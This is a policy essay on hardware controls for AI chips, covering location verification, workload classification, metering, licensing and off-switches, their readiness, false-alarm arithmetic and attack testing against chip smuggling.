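# Evidence and pilots before hardware controls on AI chips are required

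## What hardware controls on AI chips are and how far each has been built

An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of multiplications and additions, many at a time, to train and run AI models. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia, such as the A100 and the H100. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, and the developers of the most capable models link thousands of such chips in one data centre. A hardware control is a mechanism in, on or tied to an AI chip that reports on or limits where the chip runs, who uses it, or what they use it for. It may be a circuit, a piece of firmware (the low-level software that a chip loads when it starts) or an external program that queries the chip.

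Regulators like chips because they are easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. A trained model or an algorithm is information, so anyone who has it can copy it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that large training runs need physical sites that draw a great deal of power, that sellers can refuse to supply chips, and that arithmetic operations can be counted. Chip manufacture is also highly concentrated. As of 2023, TSMC of Taiwan dominated the most advanced production, and its only rivals were Samsung and Intel.

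The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and revised the rules a year later, using performance thresholds to decide which chips they cover. The main reason is military. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wants rules like those for foreign sales of military equipment. According to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026), he said that he would have no business interfering if the chips were only for video games, but that the future of warfare depends on them. Washington has not been consistent, however. Around the time Mast spoke, the Trump administration was preparing to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China in return for a 25% payment to the United States. Then in November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the rules again. The Vanguard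 USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that most advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence, because BIS sees a heightened risk of diversion there. Chips are also scarce, which makes smuggled ones worth more. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes chip production as the binding constraint on new computing capacity.

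Diversion means moving a lawfully exported chip to a place or user that the export rules forbid. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy described the usual route. A shell company or distributor in a third country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. A shipment may contain anywhere from a handful of GPUs to 10,000. The same article cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reaching China in three months, so when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion, it was hard to believe even then. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, citing a congressional release, reports that US prosecutors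 charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Charges alone don't prove smuggling, and the scale of diversion remains in dispute. Haydn Belfield, whom Ansari quotes, wrote in 2025 that most assessments found it relatively small.

An export licence controls whether a chip may leave the country, but it gives the exporting government no way to know where the chip goes afterwards, and BIS has few people to track it. Hardware controls are meant to fill this gap. The proposal closest to law is the Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require location verification. Eastland reported on 4 December 2026, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that congressional leaders had cleared the Act for inclusion in the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

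### The families of control

A location check tests whether a chip is where its owner is authorized to keep it. An inspector can do this in person with a list of serial numbers. In a delay-based location check, a trusted server at a known place (the landmark server) instead times the chip's reply to a request. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. The reply relies on attestation, a signed statement by which the chip proves its identity and the state of its software. H100s can already produce one, and Transformer reports a successful demonstration on them. Brass and Aarne, whose study Ansari relies on here, estimated that several dozen landmark servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. Honest owners might welcome the check because it would let them show cheaply that they have not passed their chips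 on, as O'Gara and colleagues argue in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025). The check would not show who is using the chips over the internet.

Workload classification infers what a group of chips is doing from signs such as power draw, network traffic, and core and memory activity. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, on data from an MIT computing cluster. Cloud companies already collect much of the necessary data for billing and fraud detection. But the 95% was measured on workloads that nobody was trying to disguise, and nobody has systematically tested such classifiers on customers who hide their training runs.

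Compute metering counts the floating-point operations (FLOP) a chip performs. The EU's AI Act already uses this unit, placing extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers report their own totals, and neither the EU, the United States nor Britain has an independent technical means of checking them. An H100 contains performance counters that could serve as a crude meter, though engineers designed them for debugging and firmware can access them. Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading small security blocks across the chip, each with a usage allowance that falls as the chip computes. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would take up 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of an H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors per block is too few once designers add protection against electrical probing.

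An operating licence gives a chip permission to run for a limited time. The chip checks for a signed, current licence from its manufacturer or a regulator, and stops or slows down without one. Petrie's earlier paper, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024), argues that a firmware update could add this to existing chips within a year if they have certain fairly common security features. In a version from the research institute RAND, an unlicensed GPU drops to 1% of its performance. RAND compares this with Intel On Demand, through which Intel unlocks processor features for customers who pay.

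In most designs, a chip needs a regularly renewed licence to operate, and it is switched off remotely by withholding the renewal. The chip then stops even if its holder has disconnected it from the network, which would block a command to shut down. In Petrie's off-switch, each security block guards logic that the chip cannot work without, so an attacker has to deal with thousands of blocks. Throttling slows the chip instead of stopping it. Another proposal limits fast connections to a fixed group of approved chips, so that smugglers could not assemble a large cluster from small shipments.

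Enclosures protect the other controls from someone with physical access to the chip. A tamper-evident enclosure keeps a lasting mark of any tampering for an inspector to find, while a tamper-proof one defeats the attempt or destroys the device. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early sketch of "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", proposed a tamper-proof design, with a secure processor in a sealed chassis that nobody could subvert without permanently disabling the computer. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) added that the design should be open to public audit and should resist even state-level attackers. Ansari quotes later work on the same idea, which concedes that "early versions may need to compromise on security" and estimates that high physical security could take several years.

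### Reporting or stopping, software or circuits

Location checks, workload classification and metering report on a chip, while operating licences, switch-offs, throttles and connection limits stop or restrict it. An official can investigate a false location report before acting on it, but a wrongly refused licence halts a lawful data centre, perhaps in the middle of a training run, before anyone has investigated. Ansari regards the main objection to remote disablement as political, because few states that import chips will want a foreign government to be able to turn off their computers. The International Atomic Energy Agency, often used as a model in this literature, inspects reactors with their owners' consent and cannot shut them down remotely. A reporting control can easily become one that stops chips. This happens to a meter once somebody sets a maximum, and to a location check once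 a licence depends on the result.

Controls are also harder to undo when they are built into silicon than when they are software. A manufacturer can correct or withdraw firmware with another update, but a circuit stays for the life of the chip. If a cryptographic method built into the hardware becomes obsolete, the hardware has to be replaced, as the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, has warned. Petrie's off-switch has its public keys wired into read-only memory, where no update can replace them. Permanence is also an advantage, because an attacker may be able to remove any control that the manufacturer can remove with software. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Aarne, Fist and Withers, suggests a compromise in which the law requires the security features in the most powerful chips but leaves them idle until they are needed. Even then, any flaw in the circuit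 ships with every chip. A legal duty to use a control is therefore easiest to undo when it covers reporting software and hardest when it covers a circuit that can stop the chip. It seems reasonable to ask for more evidence before requiring such a circuit.

### How ready each control is

Ansari's April 2026 preprint is the fullest attempt to assess how far these ideas have been developed. It sorts 20 mechanisms into four tiers and ties each tier to the technology readiness scale, which runs from level 1 (a bare concept) to level 9 (a system proven in use). Several mechanisms appear twice because easy and hard versions of the same idea can be years apart in development.

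| Tier and readiness levels | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable (7–9) | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud providers' records; workload classification with cooperative users; power monitoring; analysis of trade data; physical inspection; refusal of cloud access; export controls; compute licensing based on reports |
| Near-term (4–6) | Needs engineering but no basic research | Workload classification against evasive users; identity checks on cloud customers; location checks by software; chip registries; remote attestation with commercial technology; external limits on cluster size; controls on chipmaking supplies |
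| Requires R&D (2–3) | Plausible, without a working prototype | On-chip metering; attestation of workloads; proof of training; FlexHEG guarantees; remote attestation that resists states; off-switches; remote disablement; licensing that the chip enforces |
| Speculative (1) | Concept only | Training runs that start only with several parties' cryptographic approval; on-chip connection limits; remote disablement as a political matter |

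The top row contains records, inspections, customs data, ordinary law, and classifiers that read signals a data centre already gives off. None of these requires a change to the chip. Software location checks are in the next row, and a tamper-resistant hardware version would need R&D. Nearly all the measures that would change the chip itself are in the two lowest rows.

Ansari's main finding from this is that the controls most needed for an international treaty are the least mature. A domestic regulator can summon a cloud company's records and fine it for lying, so mechanisms from the upper rows are often enough. Rival states need proof that does not depend on the other side's good faith or expose its secrets. That might come from on-chip metering, FlexHEG enclosures, off-switches, or proof of training, in which a developer logs snapshots of a model as it learns so that an inspector can replay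 parts of the process. None of these has got beyond level 3. Physical inspection is the exception, because it is both ready and useful to a treaty. Even advocates accept much of this. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) want compute caps and offline licensing as parts of a global "pause button" for AI, but they concede that mechanisms requiring hardware changes are among those not ready to deploy.

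The ratings are Ansari's own reading of the published literature. Ansari convened no panel of engineers, took the more cautious view where sources disagreed, and acknowledges that secret or proprietary work may be further along. CNAS is more optimistic, holding that much of the necessary functionality is already widespread on commercial chips. Petrie's estimate of one year for licensing by firmware is also hard to reconcile with Ansari's rating of level 2 or 3 for licensing that the chip enforces. I suspect the disagreement is largely about the threat model, meaning the assumptions about who might attack the control and with what access, money and skill. Commercial security features mostly protect one cloud customer from another. They do little against an owner with a laboratory, and CNAS says they need hardening before anyone relies on them to enforce export rules. A readiness level is therefore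 of little use to a legislator unless the threat model is stated with it.

The lead times are rough estimates too. In January 2024 CNAS estimated that leading firms could achieve adequate hardware security with 18 months to 4 years of work, with tamper resistance the hard part. Ansari applies that range to on-chip metering, proof of training, FlexHEG and chip-enforced licensing, then adds 4 years, a figure taken from Aarne and colleagues, for the new chips to spread widely enough to matter. The total is 5.5 to 8 years, which Ansari rounds up to between 6 and "8+". If firms had begun in earnest when Ansari's preprint appeared, the controls would have become widespread between late 2031 and spring 2034. The new chips take years to spread because those already in use keep working without the new circuits. Firmware can avoid much of this delay where existing chips have the right security features,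 and CNAS proposed starting with firmware on chips exported to places where diversion is likely.

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026), published in July 2026, gives some idea of how much work remains on throttling designs. Ma and Forzani, with two colleagues at Princeton University, looked for parts of a GPU that could be restricted to slow a language model without crippling other programs. They chose four points in the chip's memory system. Cutting the main on-chip cache to an eighth of its capacity caused an 80% slowdown in the phase when the model reads its prompt, but barely slowed the phase when it writes its answer. Making the same cache eight times slower to respond mainly slowed the writing phase. Three of the throttles would each add about 5,000 to 11,000 one-bit storage elements, which is trivial on a chip of this size. The fourth,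 which restricts access to the memory inside each core, would add none. Most of the six non-AI programs tested slowed far less than the language model did.

These numbers are encouraging, but they come from software that simulates an A100, and the team built no chip. Ma and Forzani assume that an attacker may hold the chip but cannot alter its circuits. That assumption is doubtful for a smuggled chip in a well-equipped laboratory, though their main concern is an AI system that misbehaves on its owner's machine. They do not specify who would send the signal to throttle or on what grounds. The design would probably rate a 2 or a 3 on Ansari's scale.

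Even a 9 would show only that a control works as a piece of engineering. A government that makes one compulsory is relying on five claims:

1. The control measures correctly, so that a chip it places in Malaysia really is in Malaysia.
2. It withstands attack by people who possess the chip and have money riding on the result.
3. It does not harm lawful users, whether through false alarms, lost performance, leaked secrets or machines that stop without cause.
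4. It reduces the activity that the law is aimed at, such as diversion.
5. It still helps after buyers and evaders react, when buyers can choose chips without the control and evaders can look for computing power elsewhere.

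## Testing whether a control measures what it claims to measure

A control that reports on chips has a miss rate, the share of real violations it does not report, and a false alarm rate, the share of lawful chips it wrongly reports. The design alone does not determine either rate, because both also depend on where the chips are, how the local network carries traffic and how the owners behave. The delay-based location check is a good place to begin because Congress may soon require something like it and the physics is simple.

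### From a delay to a distance

An unsigned implementation note that draws on interviews with seven academics, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, sets out a procedure along these lines:

1. The chip's owner opens the data centre's firewall to the landmark servers, since firewalls usually block such requests.
2. The chip proves its identity with a certificate that the manufacturer stored on it. Most GPUs cannot run the network protocol themselves, so an ordinary processor (CPU) in the same machine relays the GPU's signed messages.
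3. A landmark server sends a request, starts a clock, and stops it when the reply arrives. It does this about 20 times and keeps the fastest result.
4. The landmark converts that time into a maximum distance. Several landmarks do the same, and the chip must lie where their circles overlap.
5. The operators repeat the measurement over hours or days and flag a chip only if the suspicious readings persist.

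The conversion in step 4 uses one formula:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels through glass fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go out and come back, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most 100 km of distance. In a vacuum, light travels at about 300 km per millisecond, which raises the limit to 150 km.

The landmark keeps the fastest reply because congestion and detours can only add time. A fast reply proves that the chip is near, but slow replies don't prove that it is far away, so *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes round-trip time as one-sided evidence. The check can establish that a chip is not in China but cannot confirm that it is.

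Suppose a data centre in Kuala Lumpur buys a chip, and the landmark is in the same city. Leaving aside disputed islands in the South China Sea, the nearest part of China is Hainan, about 1,870 km away. If the fastest reply takes 3 ms, the chip is within 300 km of the landmark at fibre speed and within 450 km at vacuum speed. It cannot be in China on either assumption, though it might be in Singapore, about 300 km away. A reply rules out Hainan if it arrives in less than 18.7 ms, assuming fibre speed, or about 12.5 ms, assuming vacuum speed.

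Now suppose the chip needs 10 ms to sign its reply. The landmark's clock measures signing and travel time together, so 3 ms becomes 13 ms. The distance bound grows from 300 km to 1,300 km at fibre speed, and from 450 km to 1,950 km at vacuum speed. The vacuum bound now includes Hainan, so an honest chip in Kuala Lumpur fails the check. The verifier could subtract 10 ms from every measurement, but that is safe only if no chip can sign faster. A chip that signs in 1 ms could use the other 9 ms for travel and sit 900 km outside the calculated limit. A forum post, *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, proposes measuring the network delay separately with an ordinary ping, and suggests that signing probably takes under 1 ms or a constant time. Manufacturers could check this by timing signatures on each chip model, both idle and under load.

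The assumed signal speed matters just as much. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), works through an example using real delays between data centres. A chip in Tokyo answers a landmark in Osaka with an average one-way delay of 4.665 ms, which puts it within 933 km at fibre speed. The study correctly concludes that the chip is not plausibly in China, but the margin is small, because the eastern tip of China's Jilin province is about 955 km from Osaka. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the bound is 1,400 km and includes Shanghai. For a chip in Shanghai, the delay is 24.24 ms and the bound at fibre speed is 4,848 km, so a regulator could not rule out China and would have grounds to investigate.

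If the check assumes that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, no smuggler can beat it, but it will fail to clear many legitimate chips. After experimenting with real delays, IAPS thought this would happen often, perhaps in more than half of cases. The study calls these results false negatives because the check fails to confirm something true, but a regulator who treats unconfirmed chips as suspect would experience them as false alarms. Assuming fibre speed instead clears more legitimate chips, but someone with a faster link could defeat the check.

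Internet traffic also follows commercial agreements between carriers rather than the shortest path, so a packet from Moscow to New York may travel 11,050 km to cover a distance of 7,500 km. IAPS reports an average round trip of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is roughly nine times as far away. At fibre speed, 356 ms gives a bound of 35,600 km, which covers the whole planet.

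To address this, the implementation note proposes having landmarks at known locations ping each other and fitting a curve of distance against delay so that about 95% of the observed pairs fall below it. The curve gives tighter bounds than the speed of light does, but these are statistical estimates rather than physical limits, because about one pair in twenty lay farther apart than the curve allows. A check calibrated this way will miss some diverted chips even if nobody cheats, and only trials in the region concerned can show how many.

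### What the trials have shown

Researchers can locate ordinary computers on the internet fairly well. The implementation note cites experiments that achieved about 100 km accuracy in Europe with 80 landmarks, and similar precision in the United States with 450. Both regions have dense, well-connected networks. Malaysia and Indonesia are harder cases, and the note says that accuracy in the permitted countries still needs empirical validation.

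Public evidence on location verification for AI chips is thin. Transformer reports that the demonstration on Nvidia's H100 used landmark servers from Google Cloud Run, a commercial service, which suggests that a network would need little new equipment. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the prototype as "rudimentary". Neither account identifies who ran the demonstration or gives the number of chips tested or the error in kilometres. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, nevertheless presents location verification as "proven technology". One successful demonstration does not show how often a chip in Johor or Jakarta would fail the check even though it is where its owner says it is, which lawful buyers will want to know. Nvidia has since confirmed that it is developing such a check, reportedly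 for its newer Blackwell chips first.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates* does report distances for GPUs, placing a rented Nvidia B200 to within 79 km and an older V100 to within 298 km. The B200 was near a dense group of landmarks, while the nearest honest landmark to the V100 was farther away, so an accuracy figure means little without the density of landmarks. Unlike the method IAPS proposed, this one recognises each GPU by small physical peculiarities instead of a secret key, and its guarantees are weaker.

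The check must also identify which chip replied to a landmark. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel developed physical fingerprints for this purpose because they were concerned that someone with access to a chip might extract its key. They re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests, but such tests cannot reliably reveal rare false matches. If two randomly chosen chips had a 1 in 10,000 chance of having matching fingerprints, a trial with twenty chips would almost certainly not detect the problem, yet in a population of a million, each chip would match about a hundred others.

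Some chips produce no measurement. A chip can reply to a landmark only once it has been installed, switched on and connected, so the check can't locate chips in transit or in a warehouse, which is when smugglers often divert them. If a smuggled chip then never contacts a landmark, the regulator gets no reply, just as it would from a broken chip, a spare chip or a chip in a data centre cut off from the internet. A trial that counted only the chips that replied would therefore understate the miss rate. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Chip Security Act would let owners of offline sites use periodic audits instead.

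Even a correct location does not show who is using the chip. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, concludes that location data cannot support useful judgements about national security without far more context, since a GPU in Singapore might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. This conclusion is too strong for ordinary smuggling, where the chip's location is itself the violation, but it is a sound objection to treating a passed location check as proof of lawful use.

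### Two estimates of the cost

The cost estimates of less than $1 million over several years and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year are for different networks. Both are attributed to IAPS, and Avellar and Grunewald credit both to the 2024 study.

The 2024 study addressed only how to confirm that a chip is outside the restricted countries. It estimated that this would take several dozen landmarks, with a few per continent in places far from China and Russia and more in East Asia and Eastern Europe. Each landmark server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, though the study called these figures extremely tentative. At the top of both ranges, three dozen servers would cost $108,000 to install and $234,000 a year to run, which keeps the three-year total below $1 million, at $810,000.

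The larger estimate, which Transformer also attributes to IAPS, assumes 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. It assumes several times as many servers as the smaller estimate, each costing roughly four to twelve times as much to run, and covers one year instead of several. The network's size is consistent with AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), which says that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide and that a network aimed at smuggling hotspots could be smaller. More landmarks give tighter bounds and leave fewer compliant chips in doubt, so part of the extra money goes toward a lower false alarm rate.

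The cost of the firmware is also unclear. Avellar and Grunewald give "under $1 million" as the cost of developing it and list the servers separately. In the 2024 study, that figure covered setting up and maintaining the whole scheme, but the study priced only the servers. A serious network would probably cost several million dollars a year, plus a modest sum for software. Even $12.5 million a year, spread over a million chips, is $12.50 per chip, which is trivial compared with the price of an AI chip. Neither estimate includes the cost of investigating alarms, which could easily be larger.

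### Signals against inspections

A regulator could instead send someone to check where the chips are. Avellar and Grunewald compare the delay-based check with other ways to locate chips, and rate each for effectiveness and intrusiveness.

| Method | How it works | Effectiveness | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | An inspector compares serial numbers with the records | High | Invasive |
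| Random return request | The owner ships a named chip to a US post, for example within 24 to 48 hours | High | Relatively invasive |
| Delay-based location check | A landmark server times the chip's reply | High | Not invasive |
| Fixed video cameras | An auditor watches the server room remotely | Medium | Relatively invasive, for the set-up only |
| Guided video tour | Staff carry a camera where the auditor directs | Medium | Relatively invasive |
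| Export documents | An auditor traces a sample of chips through invoices and shipping records | Low | Not invasive |

These ratings are judgements, unsupported by error rates. The delay-based check is rated "high", the same as an inspection, although inspections are an established practice and the same comparison lists the check as "novel". Sworn statements by buyers would presumably rank at the bottom with the documents. They cost almost nothing, and a shell company that plans to disappear has little reason to fear a perjury charge.

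Inspections also have a miss rate. Avellar and Grunewald describe the 2026 indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men showed inspectors non-working dummy servers, repackaged with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers, after the real servers had gone to China. One of the accused allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. An inspector who checks only labels and serial numbers has not verified the servers themselves. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment runs and, where there is time, asking a powered-on chip to attest to its identity. The inspector would then rely on the same signed reply as the landmark server, but while standing next to the machine.

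Inspectors also need to know which chips should be in the building. BIS has quantities from licence applications and export filings, but these show what the exporter has shipped over the years, not what is in the building today. With a reliable inventory, inspectors can check a random sample instead of every chip. If a fraction *f* of the listed chips is missing, a sample of *n* chips will include at least one missing chip with a probability of about 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. For a large stock, a sample of 300 gives a 95% chance of detecting the loss if 1% of the chips are missing, and a sample of five gives a 97% chance if half are missing. Sampling therefore works best against the wholesale diversion that Grunewald has described, in which entire shipments disappear, and poorly against an owner who sells a few chips at a time.

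Asking for randomly chosen chips to be returned relies on the same arithmetic, but inspectors don't have to travel. Data centres replace some chips anyway. A study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, which Avellar and Grunewald cite, found that staff replaced about 0.45% of them each year. The method requires secure storage and trained staff at embassies or consulates, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

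Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared the costs and benefits of location verification methods for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. They found that signal timing and physical inspection were the two best methods, and that timing was the more cost-effective. They expect the most effective arrangement to be a timing system with a small number of inspections. A cheaper method can be more cost-effective even if it makes more mistakes, so the comparison doesn't establish that timing is accurate. The combination also makes statistical sense, because nobody can calculate the timing system's miss rate without independent knowledge of where chips are, which inspections supply.

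### Why most alarms may be false

Even an accurate check can produce mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose, for example, that a requirement covers 1,000,000 chips, and the check detects 90% of diverted chips and wrongly flags 0.5% of lawful ones.

Suppose a check flags 90% of diverted chips and 0.5% of lawful ones. If 10,000 out of 1 million chips are diverted, the check raises 9,000 true alarms and 4,950 false ones, so about 65% of its alarms are true. If only 1,000 are diverted, the same check with the same error rates raises 900 true alarms and 4,995 false ones, so about 15% are true.

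| Diverted chips | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (1%) | 9,000 | 4,950 | 65% |
| 5,000 (0.5%) | 4,500 | 4,975 | 47% |
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 900 | 4,995 | 15% |

The middle row roughly matches a figure from Nvidia. *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) quotes a company spokesperson who put the diversion found in recent court cases at "less than one half of one percent". Nvidia has an interest in a low number, and court cases include only detected smuggling, so the true rate could be higher than any in the table. Without knowing that rate, a regulator cannot tell how likely an alarm is to indicate real diversion.

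The false alarm rate matters even more. If half of all compliant chips went unconfirmed, as IAPS feared might happen at vacuum speed, there would be 495,000 false alarms alongside the 9,000 true ones in the first row. Fewer than 2% of alarms would then be true, so the regulator would do about as well by picking chips at random.

Repeated checks can increase or reduce false alarms. Suppose operators test every chip once a week and act on any single failure. If each test has an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, 23% of honest chips would fail at least once a year. If operators act only on two failures in a row, the false alarm rate for any pair of tests falls to 0.0025%, or about 25 chips in the first row of the table. Detection also falls, from 90% to 81%, but over 99% of the alarms are true.

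That improvement depends on the errors being independent, and many would not be. A chip that fails because of temporary congestion will usually pass a second test, but chips in a data centre whose carrier always sends traffic by an indirect route will fail every time. The implementation note suggests tracing the path of the packets and asking the internet provider about its network before anyone opens a formal investigation. False alarms caused by routing would also come in blocks, because thousands of chips in one building share the same connection. A single visit might resolve all of them, but a trial with 10,000 chips in one data centre would test only one network route.

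Hoefer objects that lawful firms would spend their time reporting false positives while sophisticated smugglers carried on. Whether this is fair depends mostly on what follows an alarm. If 15% of alarms are true, an alarm is ample reason to ask the owner for a video tour, but not nearly enough to shut down a data centre. Avellar and Grunewald similarly propose using timing as the first line of detection, with inspections where something looks wrong. The implementation note promotes location checks, but it accepts that any mechanism to throttle or deactivate chips after a failed check should wait until the system's accuracy and security have been thoroughly validated.

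### Workloads and power

A classifier's accuracy is the share of all its answers that are correct, so it doesn't show how the errors divide between misses and false alarms. If 1% of the jobs on a cluster were AI training, a program that labelled every job "not training" would be 99% accurate and detect none of the training. The published figure for workload classification, 95% accuracy on cooperative users' data, has this limitation, even though it sounds better than anything available for location.

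Suppose, more generously, that the classifier is right 95% of the time, both for training runs that the law covers and for other jobs. If 1,000 of 100,000 jobs are covered training runs, it would flag 950 of them and 4,950 other jobs, so about 16% of its flags would be correct. In practice, the law would probably also apply only to some training, such as runs above a certain size or by a particular customer, and a classifier that recognises training in general does not identify either.

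Classifiers could also use other signals. Ansari mentions a RAND proposal to measure the share of instructions that multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total, which is most of what an AI model does. But accuracy falls when a developer spreads one training run over several cloud providers, because each provider sees only part of it. The 95% comes from people who had no reason to hide, so it should count as an upper limit on performance against evaders.

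Power monitoring has the advantage that data centres already meter their electricity. Training a large model produces high, steady consumption over a long period. Ansari gives the example of BLOOM, a language model whose training used about 3,600 kWh a day, an average of 150 kW. An inspector can use a site's energy consumption to estimate roughly how much computation it could have done. Much as with signal delays, the inference works in only one direction. Very low power use rules out a huge training run, but high use does not confirm one, because the site may equally be simulating the climate, modelling molecules or pricing financial products.

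According to Ansari, no published study reports how often power monitoring would mistake such work for AI training, and regulators need those error bounds before they base decisions on power data. Ansari's most mature tier includes power monitoring, but that rating therefore applies to the meters, not to the inference a regulator wants to draw from them.

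## Testing whether a control withstands attack and creates new weaknesses

A 90% detection rate measured on cooperative owners is weak evidence of how well a check will detect an owner who is paid to hide. A smuggler can buy one chip, try to fool the check in private, and use whatever works on the whole shipment. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of fooling the check, he has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. After a success, the check would miss all of his chips instead of a tenth of them. Its accuracy on everyone else would stay the same, so a regulator who looks only at that figure would not notice the failure.

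O'Gara and colleagues point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that the user may also be the attacker. Commercial chip security rarely accounts for this. Ansari quotes RAND's conclusion that the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Academic research published in 2025 showed that people with physical access to a server can forge attestations from widely used processors, so a check that relies on attestation alone cannot be trusted when the server's owner may be the attacker.

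### Who the attacker is

A security evaluation starts with the threat model, because testers need to know which attackers a control must withstand. Ansari sorts attackers into three tiers by ability. Commercial evaders want to avoid a fee or a reporting duty and mostly look for flaws in software. Well-funded groups outside government, such as criminal networks, can also physically attack some chips with equipment that anyone can buy. States have laboratories for diagnosing faults in semiconductors, where specialists can examine and alter individual circuits.

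CNAS classifies attackers partly by how much they mind being caught, which is separate from their technical skill. A shell company that plans to disappear may have little technical skill, but it has no reason to fear an inspection a year later. A state that has signed a treaty is highly skilled and has good reason to hide how it uses that skill.

| Attacker | Means | Fear of being caught | What testers should try |
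|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial evader | Its own engineers, mostly using software | High, since it has a business to lose | Flaws in firmware and in the checking of licences |
| Criminal network | Money, hired specialists and spare chips to destroy | Low once the chips have gone | Physical attacks with commercial equipment, and deception of inspectors |
| State | Laboratories, influence over local networks, access to suppliers | High under a treaty, otherwise low | Laboratory attacks, false network delays and compromised suppliers |

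A control meant to stop smuggling should at least withstand attacks by a criminal network. The Super Micro indictment alleges that the accused built dummy servers to deceive inspectors. People willing to do that would presumably also pay an engineer to deceive a landmark server. A control that only has to keep cloud companies honest could reasonably face an easier test.

### Attack tests and the cost of defeat

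Next, people who do not work for the manufacturer should attack the control. They need physical access to several chips, because they will probably destroy some, and they need the design documents, because a determined opponent will eventually obtain them. They should also attack everything around the chip. For a location check, O'Gara and colleagues list the reply time, the landmark servers and the chip itself as targets. An attacker who slows a reply only prevents the regulator from confirming the chip's location. If he copies a chip's secret key to a second chip in an approved country, the second chip can answer for the first. If he tampers with a landmark's clock, the landmark may misjudge the distance of every chip it times.

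Ansari notes that nobody has manufactured two of the stronger designs, Petrie's embedded off-switch and FlexHEG, so nobody has been able to attack a finished version of either. Much of the research on tamper resistance concerns smart cards and small controllers, which use very little power, but an AI chip draws hundreds of watts, so its enclosure has to release heat and still keep attackers out. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that if chip companies will not cooperate, researchers could begin with FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user can reconfigure.

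In 2024 CNAS recommended that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency hire teams to attack hardware controls on AI chips and reward outsiders who find flaws. It suggested starting with a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of existing chips. Longview Philanthropy's *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* offers $2 million to $10 million in total for designs, prototypes, secure enclosures and attack testing.

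An attack test should produce an estimate of what it costs to defeat the control, which the Chip Security Act would also call for. A single figure is not enough, because an attack has a cost that the attacker pays once and another that he pays for every chip:

cost per chip = one-time cost ÷ number of chips + cost of repeating the attack

The number of chips can determine which attack is cheaper. Suppose, using invented figures, that a software flaw costs $2 million to find and $200 per chip to use, while a laboratory attack costs $50,000 to prepare and $15,000 per chip. The laboratory attack would be cheaper for up to 131 chips, and the software attack would be cheaper for any larger number.

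| Chips attacked | Software flaw, cost per chip | Laboratory attack, cost per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $20,200 | $15,500 |
| 1,000 | $2,200 | $15,050 |
| 10,000 | $400 | $15,005 |

The laboratory attack is cheaper for 100 chips. But if a chip is worth $10,000 more in China than in Malaysia, the laboratory attack is never profitable, while exploiting the software flaw is profitable for 205 chips or more. A smuggler who exploits the flaw on a shipment of 10,000 chips makes $96 million after the cost of the attack. If two engineers test a control for a month and find nothing, that is weak evidence that it would withstand someone with that much to gain, so testers should always publish how much time and money they had.

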